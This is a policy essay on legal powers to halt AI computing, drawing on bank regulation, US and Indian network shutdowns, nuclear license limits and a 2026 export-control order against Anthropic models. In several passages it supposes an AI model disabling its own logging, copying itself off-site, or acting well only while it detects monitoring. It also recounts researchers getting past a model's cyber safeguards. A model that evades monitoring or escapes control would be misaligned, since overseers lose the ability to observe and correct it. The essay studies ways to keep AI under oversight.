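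The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

### An illustrative clause for compute

A compute version would have to protect different people. The bank test protects the bank, its depositors and the insurance fund, whereas a dangerous AI model could injure outsiders while its developer remained very profitable. The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill or law:

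> (1) An unsafe compute practice is an act or omission by the operator or a tenant of a licensed compute facility that
> (a) departs from a standard in the license or, where the license is silent, from generally accepted standards of prudent operation; and
> (b) if continued, is likely to create a material risk of death, serious injury or major damage outside the facility.
>
> (2) On serving a notice of charges, the regulator may order the practice to stop immediately if it is likely to create that risk before the proceedings end.
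>
> (3) If records are too incomplete to show what a model has been doing, the regulator may order work on that model to stop until the tenant has restored adequate monitoring and accounted for the gap.

Part (1)(b) requires a likely *risk* of harm. The wording follows the Deposit Insurance Fund part of the 2026 bank rule, which the agencies meant to cover practices that materially increase the chance of a costly bank failure. If the clause required likely harm, it would exclude a practice with a 2 percent chance of killing thousands of people.

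**Training continues after monitoring fails.** Suppose the software that records a model's actions during training breaks on a Friday, and the developer keeps training through the weekend. If the license requires monitoring, the developer has clearly breached it. Whether the breach creates a material risk depends on what the model can do and what it can access, which the regulator may not know. Under Part (3), the regulator would not have to settle that question and could stop the run on Monday morning.

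Accounting for the gap would be harder than restoring a bank's books. A bank can often reconstruct missing entries from customers' and other banks' records, but nobody else has a copy of a training log. The developer could instead return to the last version of the model saved before the failure and repeat the weekend's training. If the run used a quarter of the reference facility, each day of the halt would cost about $7.5 million.

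**A developer hides the theft of model weights.** Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it elsewhere. Suppose an inspector discovers that a tenant's model weights were stolen a month ago and the tenant told nobody. The weak security could be an unsafe practice because the intruder may return, and the silence could be one because the authorities cannot prepare for misuse they do not know about. If the license required a report, failing to make one would also be a violation. A statute modeled on section 1818 would make that violation a separate ground for an order, and the court in Curry held that bank regulators using that ground need not show any threat to the bank's finances.

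But a halt would do little about the stolen copy. The regulator would do better to order the tenant to disclose the theft, preserve its logs and fix the vulnerability. It should stop the computing only if the intruder still had access or a more capable model was exposed to the same vulnerability.

Suppose outside testers report that a model disabled its own logging in 3 of 100 simulated tasks. The developer replies that the simulation was unrealistic, and other qualified experts are divided. The developer has followed its license and every published testing standard. The clause probably would not support a halt, even if the result was worrying, because the regulator could not show that the developer was imprudent.

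The result would be different if the developer had broken a promise to pause at that failure rate, or had refused to run an obvious follow-up test. But a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model. The bank agencies kept the imprudence requirement because, without it, a bank could be liable merely for taking a serious risk, and taking risks is part of banking. That reason is much weaker when the risk falls on outsiders who never agreed to it. An AI halt law would therefore need a second trigger based on danger alone.

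### Who decides what is prudent

In banking, "generally accepted" reflects a large body of experience. The OCC supervises 986 institutions and the FDIC 2,700, so examiners can compare a bank with many others. Only a few developers train frontier models, and their methods change quickly, so a practice common among them might be a shared mistake. The bank agencies reserve the right to find a widespread practice imprudent, and a compute regulator would need that right even more.

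License conditions could supply some of the missing standards, especially for monitoring, security and incident reports. Technical standards bodies and developers' published safety policies could supply others. But holding each company to its own policy would give companies a reason to promise less, so the license should set a minimum.

New practices will still arise before anyone writes a standard for them. Curry held that regulators can act against a novel banking practice without first issuing formal guidance, as long as they can point to a more general standard that it violates. For AI, such a standard could be "Do not run a powerful system that you cannot observe." "Do not train a model that might deceive its developers" would be much harder to apply, because experts disagree about how to detect deception.

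The bank test also depends on examiners who see a bank's books. The Tenth Circuit (2012) noted that the FDIC had learned of one Oklahoma bank's leverage strategy through regular examinations, without waiting for a loss or a complaint. Curry also insisted that judges give weight to examiners' opinions about what is prudent. Compute examiners would need regular access to monitoring alerts, security reports and test results, as well as records of which tenant was running what. They would also need the skill to interpret this material, and unlike bank examiners, they would have no agreed measure of danger. Judges would have less reason to defer to them until they had built up a record of sound judgments.

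### Flexibility and its price

The test's open wording has let bank regulators deal with practices that Congress did not foresee in 1966. A fixed list of prohibited AI practices would probably be out of date within a year or two, and developers could design around it more easily than around a general duty of prudence.

But companies would have trouble predicting what the general duty required, and an official who disliked a developer could abuse it by calling almost any disputed decision imprudent. A nervous official could use the duty's vagueness as an excuse to wait for more evidence. Written reasons and quick access to a judge would help prevent the abuse but not the delay.

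Regulators can also change the meaning of "unsafe or unsound practice" without a vote in Congress. The OCC and FDIC took ten months to replace Horne's "possible" consequences with "likely" ones, and future agency leaders could try to change the wording back. If Congress creates a power to halt AI computing, it should probably define the harm and the required degree of risk itself. It could leave the detailed standards of prudent operation to the regulator, since those will have to change as the technology does.

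## Communications: powers to close networks in an emergency

Emergency communications powers let a government close networks across a whole area because of a war, a riot or a bomb threat, even if the companies running the networks have done nothing wrong. Nuclear and banking regulators, by contrast, usually act against one company at a time, because of a problem at that company. The United States has had an emergency communications power for decades but seldom uses it, while India uses its own dozens of times a year.

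### What the President must proclaim

The main American power is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* sets different conditions for radio and wire:

| | Radio | Wire |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The President proclaims war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or acts to preserve US neutrality | The President proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States |
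| What the President may close | Any radio station, and devices whose signals could guide navigation from more than five miles away | Any "facility or station for wire communication" |
| Time limit | None stated | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress sets a date |

In both cases the President can also have the equipment removed, or let a government department take over the facility and compensate its owner.

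Congress added the wire power in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It explained in a report that a similar power from the First World War had lapsed. The wire power has a narrower trigger than the radio power, so a hurricane could justify closing a radio station but not a telephone exchange.

Once the trigger is met, the President only has to "deem" the action necessary for national security or defense. The section has no adequate-evidence test like the nuclear regulator's, and it does not provide for notice or a hearing. Congress kept the right to end a wire closure by concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature. That check may no longer work, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot override executive decisions except through the full lawmaking process.

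The penalties are out of date. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000, which would buy about 14 seconds of computing at the reference facility's working price. Individuals risk a year in prison, or 20 years if they meant to injure the United States, so an operator's executives would have more reason to comply than the company.

### Is a data center a facility for wire communication?

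No court appears to have decided whether the wire power covers data centers. The answer depends largely on how the statute defines wire communication. *Communications Act 1934* (1934), the Federal Communications Commission's copy of the original statute, defines it as sending signals by "wire, cable, or other like connection," including "all instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to the transmission, such as those for receiving and forwarding messages.

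A government lawyer would start with inference, because a data center that answers customers' requests receives and sends signals over fiber-optic cable, and its servers are the apparatus at one end of the connection. The lawyer might even try to include training, since the chips in a large training run constantly exchange signals by cable.

The operator would reply that equipment counts only if it is incidental to transmission, and that a data center transmits data only to support its computing. Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph networks in 1942, and the FCC does not license data centers. The government's reading would also cover almost any office or factory with networked computers.

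The operator could cite *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), in which a federal appeals court interpreted similar wording. The court held that the FCC could not regulate television receivers when they were not engaged in transmission, even though they were apparatus for receiving broadcasts. That case concerned the FCC's ordinary powers rather than the President's in wartime, but it makes the argument about training look weak, though the argument about inference is at least plausible.

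The President would have a stronger legal case for closing the cables that connect the data center to the outside world. This would cut off customers and could stop a model from copying itself elsewhere, but a training run could continue inside the building. Closing the cables could also lock out engineers trying to shut the system down remotely.

Even on its broadest reading, section 706 would require the President to proclaim a war or a threat of war. A laboratory accident in which a developer lost control of its model would not obviously qualify. It might well count as a national emergency, but that trigger applies only to radio. The section is therefore a poor basis for a halt order in most of the situations that worry AI regulators.

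### SOP 303 and the BART shutdown

American officials have a separate procedure for cutting off mobile phones, called Standard Operating Procedure 303. The Department of Homeland Security adopted it in March 2006 to cover how wireless carriers shut down and restore service in a crisis. Judge Boasberg wrote in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013) that one purpose is to prevent someone from detonating a bomb remotely. According to the government's public outline, state or federal homeland security officials decide on a shutdown. A federal coordination center then checks the request with a series of questions and notifies the carriers. The protocol is only a procedure, so any legal duty to obey would have to come from another source.

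Few people had heard of it before August 2011, when Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a regional rail system, cut underground mobile service in San Francisco because of a protest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, describes the protest as peaceful in *DC Circuit Backs Agency Secrecy on "Internet Kill Switch"* (2015). Uninvolved passengers could not call for help either.

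BART does not appear to have used the federal protocol. It controlled the underground equipment and could switch it off without issuing an order. A government could similarly stop AI computing in its own data centers, or persuade a friendly operator to stop a tenant's work, without an order that the tenant could challenge. California later passed a law that generally requires officials to get a court order before interrupting communications service.

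EPIC asked DHS for the protocol in July 2012 and sued in February 2013, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. DHS had found one relevant document and withheld most of it, arguing that publication could endanger lives. EPIC called the risk too speculative because it involved "a nonexistent bomb at an indeterminate date." Boasberg ruled for EPIC in November 2013.

The appeals court reversed his decision in February 2015. According to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015), DHS did not have to identify the people disclosure would endanger, and much or all of the protocol was exempt. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016, and DHS had released parts of the protocol by that July, according to EPIC. The courts decided only what DHS had to release, so the case did not settle when a shutdown is lawful.

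DHS had a reasonable argument for hiding technical details that a bomber could exploit, but much less reason to hide who can order a shutdown and on what grounds. Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to know when officials have used a power. Early reports that DHS had used the protocol to take mobile networks offline after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing were false, according to Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks*. A compute regulator could keep a facility's security procedures confidential and still publish the trigger and the name of the official who decides.

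### A proposal to narrow section 706

Anna Eshoo, then a Democratic congresswoman from California, proposed a bill that would set much stricter conditions on the President's power. According to a summary from her office, *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, the President could act only against "an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security." The action would have to be narrowly tailored and use the least restrictive means.

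The President would have to notify congressional leaders and senior officials beforehand or within 12 hours, explaining the threat, the action, its intended length and how it met the standard. The shutdown would end after 12 hours if the President didn't give that notice, and otherwise after 48 hours unless Congress voted to continue it. Approval would need three-fifths of each chamber and at least a quarter of the minority party. If Congress refused, the President could not order another shutdown except in "a completely separate and distinct circumstance."

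The bill would also make notices public unless secrecy was necessary, and require a report from the Government Accountability Office within 90 days. Congress has not enacted the bill, and the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *War powers of President* shows no such change as of April 2026.

The bill's automatic ending is its most useful feature for a compute law. It would require supporters of a shutdown to organize to continue it, while section 706 leaves opponents to organize to stop it. But the voting threshold is very high, and 48 hours may be too short to find out why a model has behaved dangerously. If a quarter of the minority party did not support the President, a justified halt would end while engineers were still investigating. A court or an independent panel could decide on an extension faster than Congress and with less party politics.

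### India's rules and the Kashmir case

For years, Indian officials shut down the internet using a general law against public disorder. The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* created a dedicated procedure. The top civil servant for home affairs in the central or state government signs the order and gives reasons. If getting that signature is not feasible, a less senior official can sign, but the order lapses unless the top official confirms it within 24 hours. A committee of three senior officials reviews the order within five working days.

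The law behind these rules set a low threshold. It required a public emergency or a public safety interest, and officials had to consider the shutdown "necessary or expedient" for a purpose such as public order. The rules described shutdowns as temporary but set no maximum length. They did not require officials to publish orders, and they did not expressly allow the committee to cancel one.

On August 4, 2019, the authorities cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir Valley, just before the central government ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the restrictions. The following January, the Supreme Court of India (2020) ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that officials must publish every shutdown order, because people cannot challenge an order they have not seen.

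The court also required shutdowns to be proportionate. Officials must have a legitimate aim, consider alternatives and choose the least restrictive measure. They must limit the shutdown's area and length to what the emergency requires. They cannot suspend service indefinitely, and the committee must review a continuing shutdown within seven working days of its last review. When the government said it could not block social media alone, the judges said it should have tried to find out whether it could.

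But the court did not restore anyone's connection. The government had not shown the judges all the orders, and they accepted that there might still be a danger to public safety. They told officials to review the restrictions themselves. In *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020) criticize the judgment for giving no immediate relief to 12.5 million people after more than five months of restrictions. In a version of the article on the blog Law and Other Things, they add that the government faced no penalty for withholding its orders and kept mobile internet slow even after it began easing the restrictions.

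The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension Of Services) Rules, 2024* replaced the 2017 rules in November 2024. Officials must first consider whether other reasonable means would work. They must publish each order with its reasons, define the area and type of service, and set a duration of no more than 15 days. The review committee can now set an order aside, but its members are still all government officials. The rules do not require the committee to publish its findings, an omission that PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* had pointed out in the draft. The rules also do not forbid a new order when the old one expires.

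### Delhi in 2026

On July 20, 2026, the central government suspended mobile internet until 6 p.m. around Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that officials had not published the order (Hindustan Times, *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar*, 2026). On July 24, the government's sixth order extended the suspension until midnight (Hindustan Times, *In sixth order, govt extends mobile internet suspension till midnight*, 2026). The Delhi High Court agreed that day to an urgent hearing of a petition challenging the shutdown. The petition, filed more than six years after *Anuradha Bhasin*, asked for publication of the orders (Thapliyal, *PIL In Delhi High Court Challenges Internet Shutdown Around Jantar Mantar*, 2026).

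The government shut down the internet again in October, for 24 hours within four kilometers of Raisina Hill, the seat of the central government. It acted at the request of the Delhi police, who feared disorder at another protest. The day after the protest, the Supreme Court issued contempt notices over alleged breaches of its directions, which had mainly concerned public transport. The home secretary apologized but defended the shutdown as proportionate. IANS's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026) reports that he cited the police's experience in July as part of the justification. The case was still open on October 15, according to Open Magazine's *Delhi protest* (2026).

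India imposed 65 shutdowns in 2025, out of at least 313 worldwide, according to Access Now's *One region, half the world's shutdowns* (2026). Only Myanmar, where the military is fighting a civil war, had more, with at least 95. Vision IAS's *Internet Shutdowns in 2025 report by Access Now NGO released* (2026) reports that India's total was its lowest since 2017. The new rules may have helped, but one year's figure can't show that they did. From 2019 to 2025, India had more than twice as many shutdowns as any other country, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026). Nearly all were regional, and officials now use some shutdowns for routine purposes, such as preventing cheating in public exams, although the power was meant for emergencies.

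### Why a power becomes routine

Section 706 is also broad, so broad wording alone does not explain this. But an American President has to publicly proclaim a war or a threat of war before closing a wire network, and doing so hurts the President politically. In India, a state official can act on a police request about public order, and the harm falls on people who cannot make calls or do business. Review is weak because officials check their colleagues' decisions, and a 24-hour order usually expires before a judge can hear a challenge, after which the next order restarts the process.

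A compute halt would meet more resistance because a wealthy company would bear the cost, and officials might hesitate as they did at Davis-Besse. But a government that disliked a particular developer could still issue short orders repeatedly. Six consecutive 15-day orders would stop a facility for as long as one 90-day order, without officials having to make a full finding.

A compute statute could prevent this by counting all orders based on the same facts toward one time limit. It could also make an order lapse if officials did not publish it within a day, and let someone outside the government cancel orders. India's Supreme Court required publication, but its judgment did not make unpublished orders lapse, so officials could ignore the requirement until someone took them to court.

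## Shutdown duties written into the license itself

Nuclear, banking and communications regulators can stop an activity only after an official decides to act, and at Davis-Besse the officials held back. A self-executing duty requires a shutdown without a new order. US reactor licenses contain dozens of these duties, and banking law has a version based on how much capital a bank has left.

### Limits in a reactor license

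The limits are in a part of the license called the technical specifications. eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* sets out what they must contain and requires the company to derive them from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from the NRC's training material, the analysis assumes a maximum cooling-system pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the license limit is also 1,325.

The most serious limits are safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel. If a reactor exceeds one, the company must shut it down, notify the NRC and investigate the cause. The company may not restart the reactor until the NRC authorizes it. It must also set the reactor's automatic protective devices to act before a safety limit is reached.

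Limiting conditions for operation cover the equipment that a nuclear plant needs to run safely. When the plant does not meet one, the company must shut down or follow a remedy in the license, often a repair within a set time. The NRC explained in a 1980 letter that these conditions preserve redundancy, so that the plant can cope with the failure of any single component. If a backup pump breaks, even a reactor that is running normally must stop unless the company fixes the pump in time. The company can restart after the repair without asking the NRC. The new reactor licensing rules in Part 53 keep the same duty to shut down or take a permitted remedy, according to the eCFR.

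A company cannot avoid a limit by skipping the test for it. Under the NRC's *Completion Times*, part of the standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, a missed equipment test generally counts as a failure to meet the condition. A company that discovers a missed test gets at least 24 hours to perform the test, but only if it reasonably expects the equipment to pass.

### One clock, hour by hour

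In the NRC's standard example, when one of a reactor's two safety pumps fails, the company has seven days to repair it. If the pump fails at 8 a.m. on a Monday and is still broken at 8 a.m. the next Monday, the reactor must be in hot standby by 2 p.m. that day and in cold shutdown by 8 p.m. on Tuesday.

Now suppose the second pump fails at noon on the first Wednesday. The license gives no repair time for losing both pumps, so a stricter default clock, called LCO 3.0.3, starts:

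| Deadline | Hours elapsed | What the crew must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 1 p.m. | 1 | Begun to shut down |
| Wednesday, 7 p.m. | 7 | Reached hot standby: the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot |
| Thursday, 1 a.m. | 13 | Reached hot shutdown: the plant has partly cooled |
| Friday, 1 a.m. | 37 | Reached cold shutdown: the coolant is below about 200°F |

Every shutdown deadline is counted from noon on Wednesday, so a crew that reaches hot standby early has more time for the next step. If the crew repairs one pump that afternoon, it can stop the shutdown. But the seven-day repair period began on Monday, and the crew has at most one extra day to fix the other pump.

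The first hour lets the crew prepare and warn electricity grid operators, but the nuclear industry considers it too short. *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback* (Mann, 2021), a proposal from an industry task force, lists 52 immediate shutdowns in about 1,000 reactor-years, or one per reactor every 19 years. Crews completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under LCO 3.0.3, which suggests that they could often fix the problem if they had a little longer. Mann also argued that hurried crews make more mistakes, and proposed allowing 24 hours when the failure was unplanned and the company had assessed the risk.

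In November 2024, NRC staff asked the task force for a stronger safety case for the proposed delay, which was then six hours. The NRC has since approved a later version of the proposal, according to PWR Owners Group's *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025). Each plant has to apply to adopt it, and Callaway in Missouri has applied, as NRC's *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026) shows.

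### Two relief valves

The NRC allows two kinds of exception because a fixed rule will sometimes require the wrong action. Section 50.54(x) of its regulations lets a company depart from its license in an emergency to protect the public, without asking the agency first. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that the commissioners voted 5–0 in July 1982 to propose this exception. The Part 53 version applies only when the crew needs to act immediately and sees no adequate alternative that complies with the license (eCFR). At least a senior operator or an equivalent license holder must approve the departure.

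The other exception is enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce a limit for a time. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* reserves this discretion for unexpected, temporary breaches when enforcing the limit would cause a shutdown or other disruption "without a corresponding health and safety benefit." The NRC considers steady operation and cold shutdown the two safest states for a reactor, and moving between them adds risk. That argument is weaker for AI computing because stopping a training run puts no comparable strain on the equipment.

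### The NIST reactor, 2021

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, runs a 20-megawatt research reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland. On January 4, 2021, its operators moved fuel inside the reactor and left one element unlatched. They had latched it at first, but they probably knocked it loose when they checked its height, and they did a later check incorrectly.

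On February 3, the reactor shut down automatically during startup because instruments detected high radiation in the exhaust stack. Six workers had radioactive contamination on their bodies or clothing. The release outside was a small fraction of the level that would trigger an emergency under NIST's procedures.

The license prohibited cladding temperatures above 842°F (450°C). NIST told the NRC on March 2 that one fuel element had exceeded this limit. According to the NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License of National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2022), inspectors found material that had melted in and around the element's nozzle. They inferred from this damage that the temperature had exceeded the limit, and did not cite a temperature reading.

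Because NIST had exceeded a safety limit, it could not restart the reactor without the NRC's permission, so the NRC did not have to issue an order to keep it shut down. The NRC authorized a restart in March 2023, about 25 months after the accident.

The confirmatory order took effect in August 2022 and came from a mediated settlement over seven violations. Before any restart, NIST had to train its operators in fuel loading and latch checks and adopt rules for following procedures. It also had to hire outside consultants to assess its safety culture, create a system for employees to raise concerns, and look for an engineering solution that would rely less on people checking latches. The NRC waived a penalty of up to $432,000 because of NIST's corrective work. The agency said it would consider the order in any restart decision but would not base the decision on the order alone.

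The automatic shutdown mattered as much as the bar on restarting. NIST took almost a month to report that it had exceeded the safety limit, and the delay was harmless only because the reactor was already off. An AI developer that needed a month to recognize a breach could finish a training run in that time.

### Banks that run short of capital

Congress created prompt corrective action in 1991, after regulators had let many failing savings institutions stay open and lose more money. Its restrictions tighten as a bank's capital falls. Regulators use several ratios, including some that adjust for the riskiness of a bank's assets. The simplest is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's core capital with its total assets:

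| Category | Usual leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | The bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must submit a recovery plan, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | The regulator must impose further measures, such as making the bank raise capital |
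| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The regulator normally has 90 days to take control of the bank |

Some of these restrictions, such as the limit on growth, apply automatically. Closing the bank still takes a decision by officials, but the law limits how long they can wait. The regulator must appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless it and the FDIC agree on another course and document why it would be better. They must review that choice every 90 days, and the exceptions become much narrower after about nine months.

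The financial crisis that began in 2008 was the system's first severe test. More than 400 banks failed from 2008 to 2011. The Government Accountability Office reported in June 2011 that every bank that went through prompt corrective action for low capital and then failed had caused a loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund. Relative to assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had not gone through the process. The comparison leaves out banks that recovered, and regulators told GAO that the process had encouraged some banks to raise capital. But the process did not achieve its main aim of closing banks before they cost the fund money.

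The main reason is that capital is a late signal. A bank's reported capital falls when it records its losses, which may be long after it made the bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized shortly before it failed in March 2023, because its capital ratios left out most of the fall in the value of its bonds.

Officials can also help a bank avoid breaching a limit. In May 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings associations, let the California lender IndyMac count $18 million as if it had arrived by March 31. This kept IndyMac in the top capital category. It failed that July, and the Treasury Department's inspector general later exposed the backdating.

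### An illustrative condition for a compute license

The reactor and bank examples suggest basing a shutdown trigger on something that a facility can measure directly and that changes before the harm occurs. AI developers' own pause policies often refer to a model's dangerous capabilities, which are hard to measure. The following illustrative condition uses a simpler measure, the share of a model's commands that the monitoring system records. It does not come from any bill or license, and its numbers are placeholders.

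> (1) This condition applies to any job that uses more than 5 percent of the facility's chips and lets a model run commands on a computer. (2) The tenant must measure, for each 10-minute period, the percentage of these commands that its monitoring system recorded. The operator must make a separate count from records that neither the tenant nor the model can change. The lower figure applies. (3) If the figure is below 99.9 percent, the tenant must bring it back to that level within 4 hours or stop the job. The tenant may not run the job below this limit for more than 12 hours in any 30 days. (4) If the figure is below 90 percent, or either count is missing for 30 minutes, the tenant must stop the job immediately. (5) To stop a job, the tenant must within 15 minutes shut down the model and move its latest saved version to storage with no outside connection. Logging, cooling and security must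 stay on. If the tenant does not do this, the operator must. (6) After a stop under part (3), the tenant may restart the job once both counts are at least 99.9 percent. After a stop under part (4), nobody may restart it without the regulator's written permission.

Part (3) works like a limiting condition for operation and part (4) like a safety limit. If a logging server fails at 2 a.m. and the figure drops to 97 percent, the engineers have until 6 a.m. to fix it. If they can't, they must stop the job by 6:15. For a job using a quarter of the reference facility, each hour of downtime would cost about $310,000. The condition depends on the facility having a tested way to stop a job, which some 2026 bills would require.

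A tenant could game the measurement by putting a thousand commands in one script and counting them as one, so the regulator should define a command by what the machine executes. A tenant could also split a job into pieces smaller than 5 percent, so the license should require all work on the same model to be counted together.

The 12-hour cap addresses a problem that the NRC has noticed in its own time limits. A plant could alternate between different faults and run indefinitely without ever meeting the condition, so the agency's standard specifications require the company to limit the total time. NRC's *LCO Applicability*, explanatory text for another reactor design, adds that LCO 3.0.3 is not an "operational convenience" for taking backup equipment out of service.

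Using the lower of two counts will cause some unnecessary stops, because a fault in either counter can trigger one. Many of these faults would be fixed within the four-hour repair time, avoiding a stop. A false stop under part (4) would be more expensive, since waiting five days for permission to restart would cost about $37.5 million. The regulator should have someone on duty who can approve a restart within hours if the records show that only the counter failed. Requiring both counts to fall would prevent most false stops, but a tenant could then keep a job running by falsifying its own count.

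No list of limits will cover every hazard, as the unexpected corrosion at Davis-Besse showed. The monitoring system could record every command without anyone noticing that the commands were dangerous. A model might also behave well because its training had taught it to recognize monitoring. A regulator would therefore still need the power to issue an immediately effective order, as the NRC can under section 2.202.

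A tenant whose monitoring failed a week before a product launch would have a strong incentive to ask the regulator to waive the shutdown duty, and could argue that the model had done nothing wrong so far. The regulator should grant a waiver only if stopping would itself create a danger, such as cutting off a hospital that depended on the model. A named official should sign the waiver, publish the reasons and set it to expire within a day or two.

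Some of the pressure could come from elsewhere in the government, such as defense officials who might want an exception for a model they were using. The eCFR shows that nuclear companies can also depart from their licenses in a national security emergency established by Congress or an official order. A compute statute should state who can declare a similar exception, so that an informal phone call is not enough.

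### Who takes the measurements

Writing the shutdown duty into the license avoids a dispute over whether to act when a job exceeds the licensed limit. The company accepted that limit before anyone knew which job would exceed it, and officials do not have to assemble evidence or defend a costly decision while the work continues. The company can still challenge the limit in court, but it has to stop in the meantime.

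The weakness of these duties is that the company usually knows of a violation first, and may be the only one to know. It runs the instruments and writes the reports, and an honest report can cost it millions of dollars. NIST identified five of its seven violations itself, but a company facing ruin might be less candid. The second count in part (2) helps only if the operator is independent of the tenant. If a developer runs its own facility, the regulator would have to install and control the second counter.

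Inspectors can check the measurements, but they cost money. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed changes that could cut the hours of direct safety inspection at US nuclear plants by 38 percent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). Morgan Lewis reports that the commissioners have since approved reductions of about that size. Nuclear regulators may be able to accept fewer inspection hours after decades of operating experience, but a new compute regulator would have no such experience. It should be able to inspect the raw records without warning, require a named executive to certify the counts, and prosecute anyone who falsifies them.

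## What existing US law can already stop

No AI developer holds a compute license, so a US official who wanted to stop a developer today would have to use a power that Congress wrote for another purpose. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models offline.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defensive security work.

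At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

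The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the document an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for particular exports. Such a letter is binding immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but this one was unprecedented in breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Gizmodo reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties." A willful violation of the export statute can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

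Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of Commerce's export regulations lets officials require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

### Two accounts of the danger

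In the letter, officials said they feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter did not mention that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which apparently prompted the order. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon, which gave the warning, is an investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing.

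According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

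If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Amazon report was poor evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous, though Anthropic was judging its own product. But on the day of the order, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details of the concern. By contrast, an immediately effective NRC order has to state the facts behind it and the reasons for not waiting.

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in daily talks with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He reserved the right to change the restrictions again, as the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports. He withdrew the June 12 controls on June 30 after a review of the diversion risk, according to his statement quoted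 in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models and quick reports of serious safeguard failures. The original letter did not specify what Anthropic needed to do to get the order lifted.

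### Is using a model an export?

Fable's users sent requests over the internet to servers that Anthropic controlled, and never received a copy of the model's weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought Commerce lacked that power.

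The Commerce Department can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's request releases any such technology. Commerce could argue that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes a program's machine-readable version, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, ordinary use of a model should not count as an export just because someone could laboriously copy the model that way.

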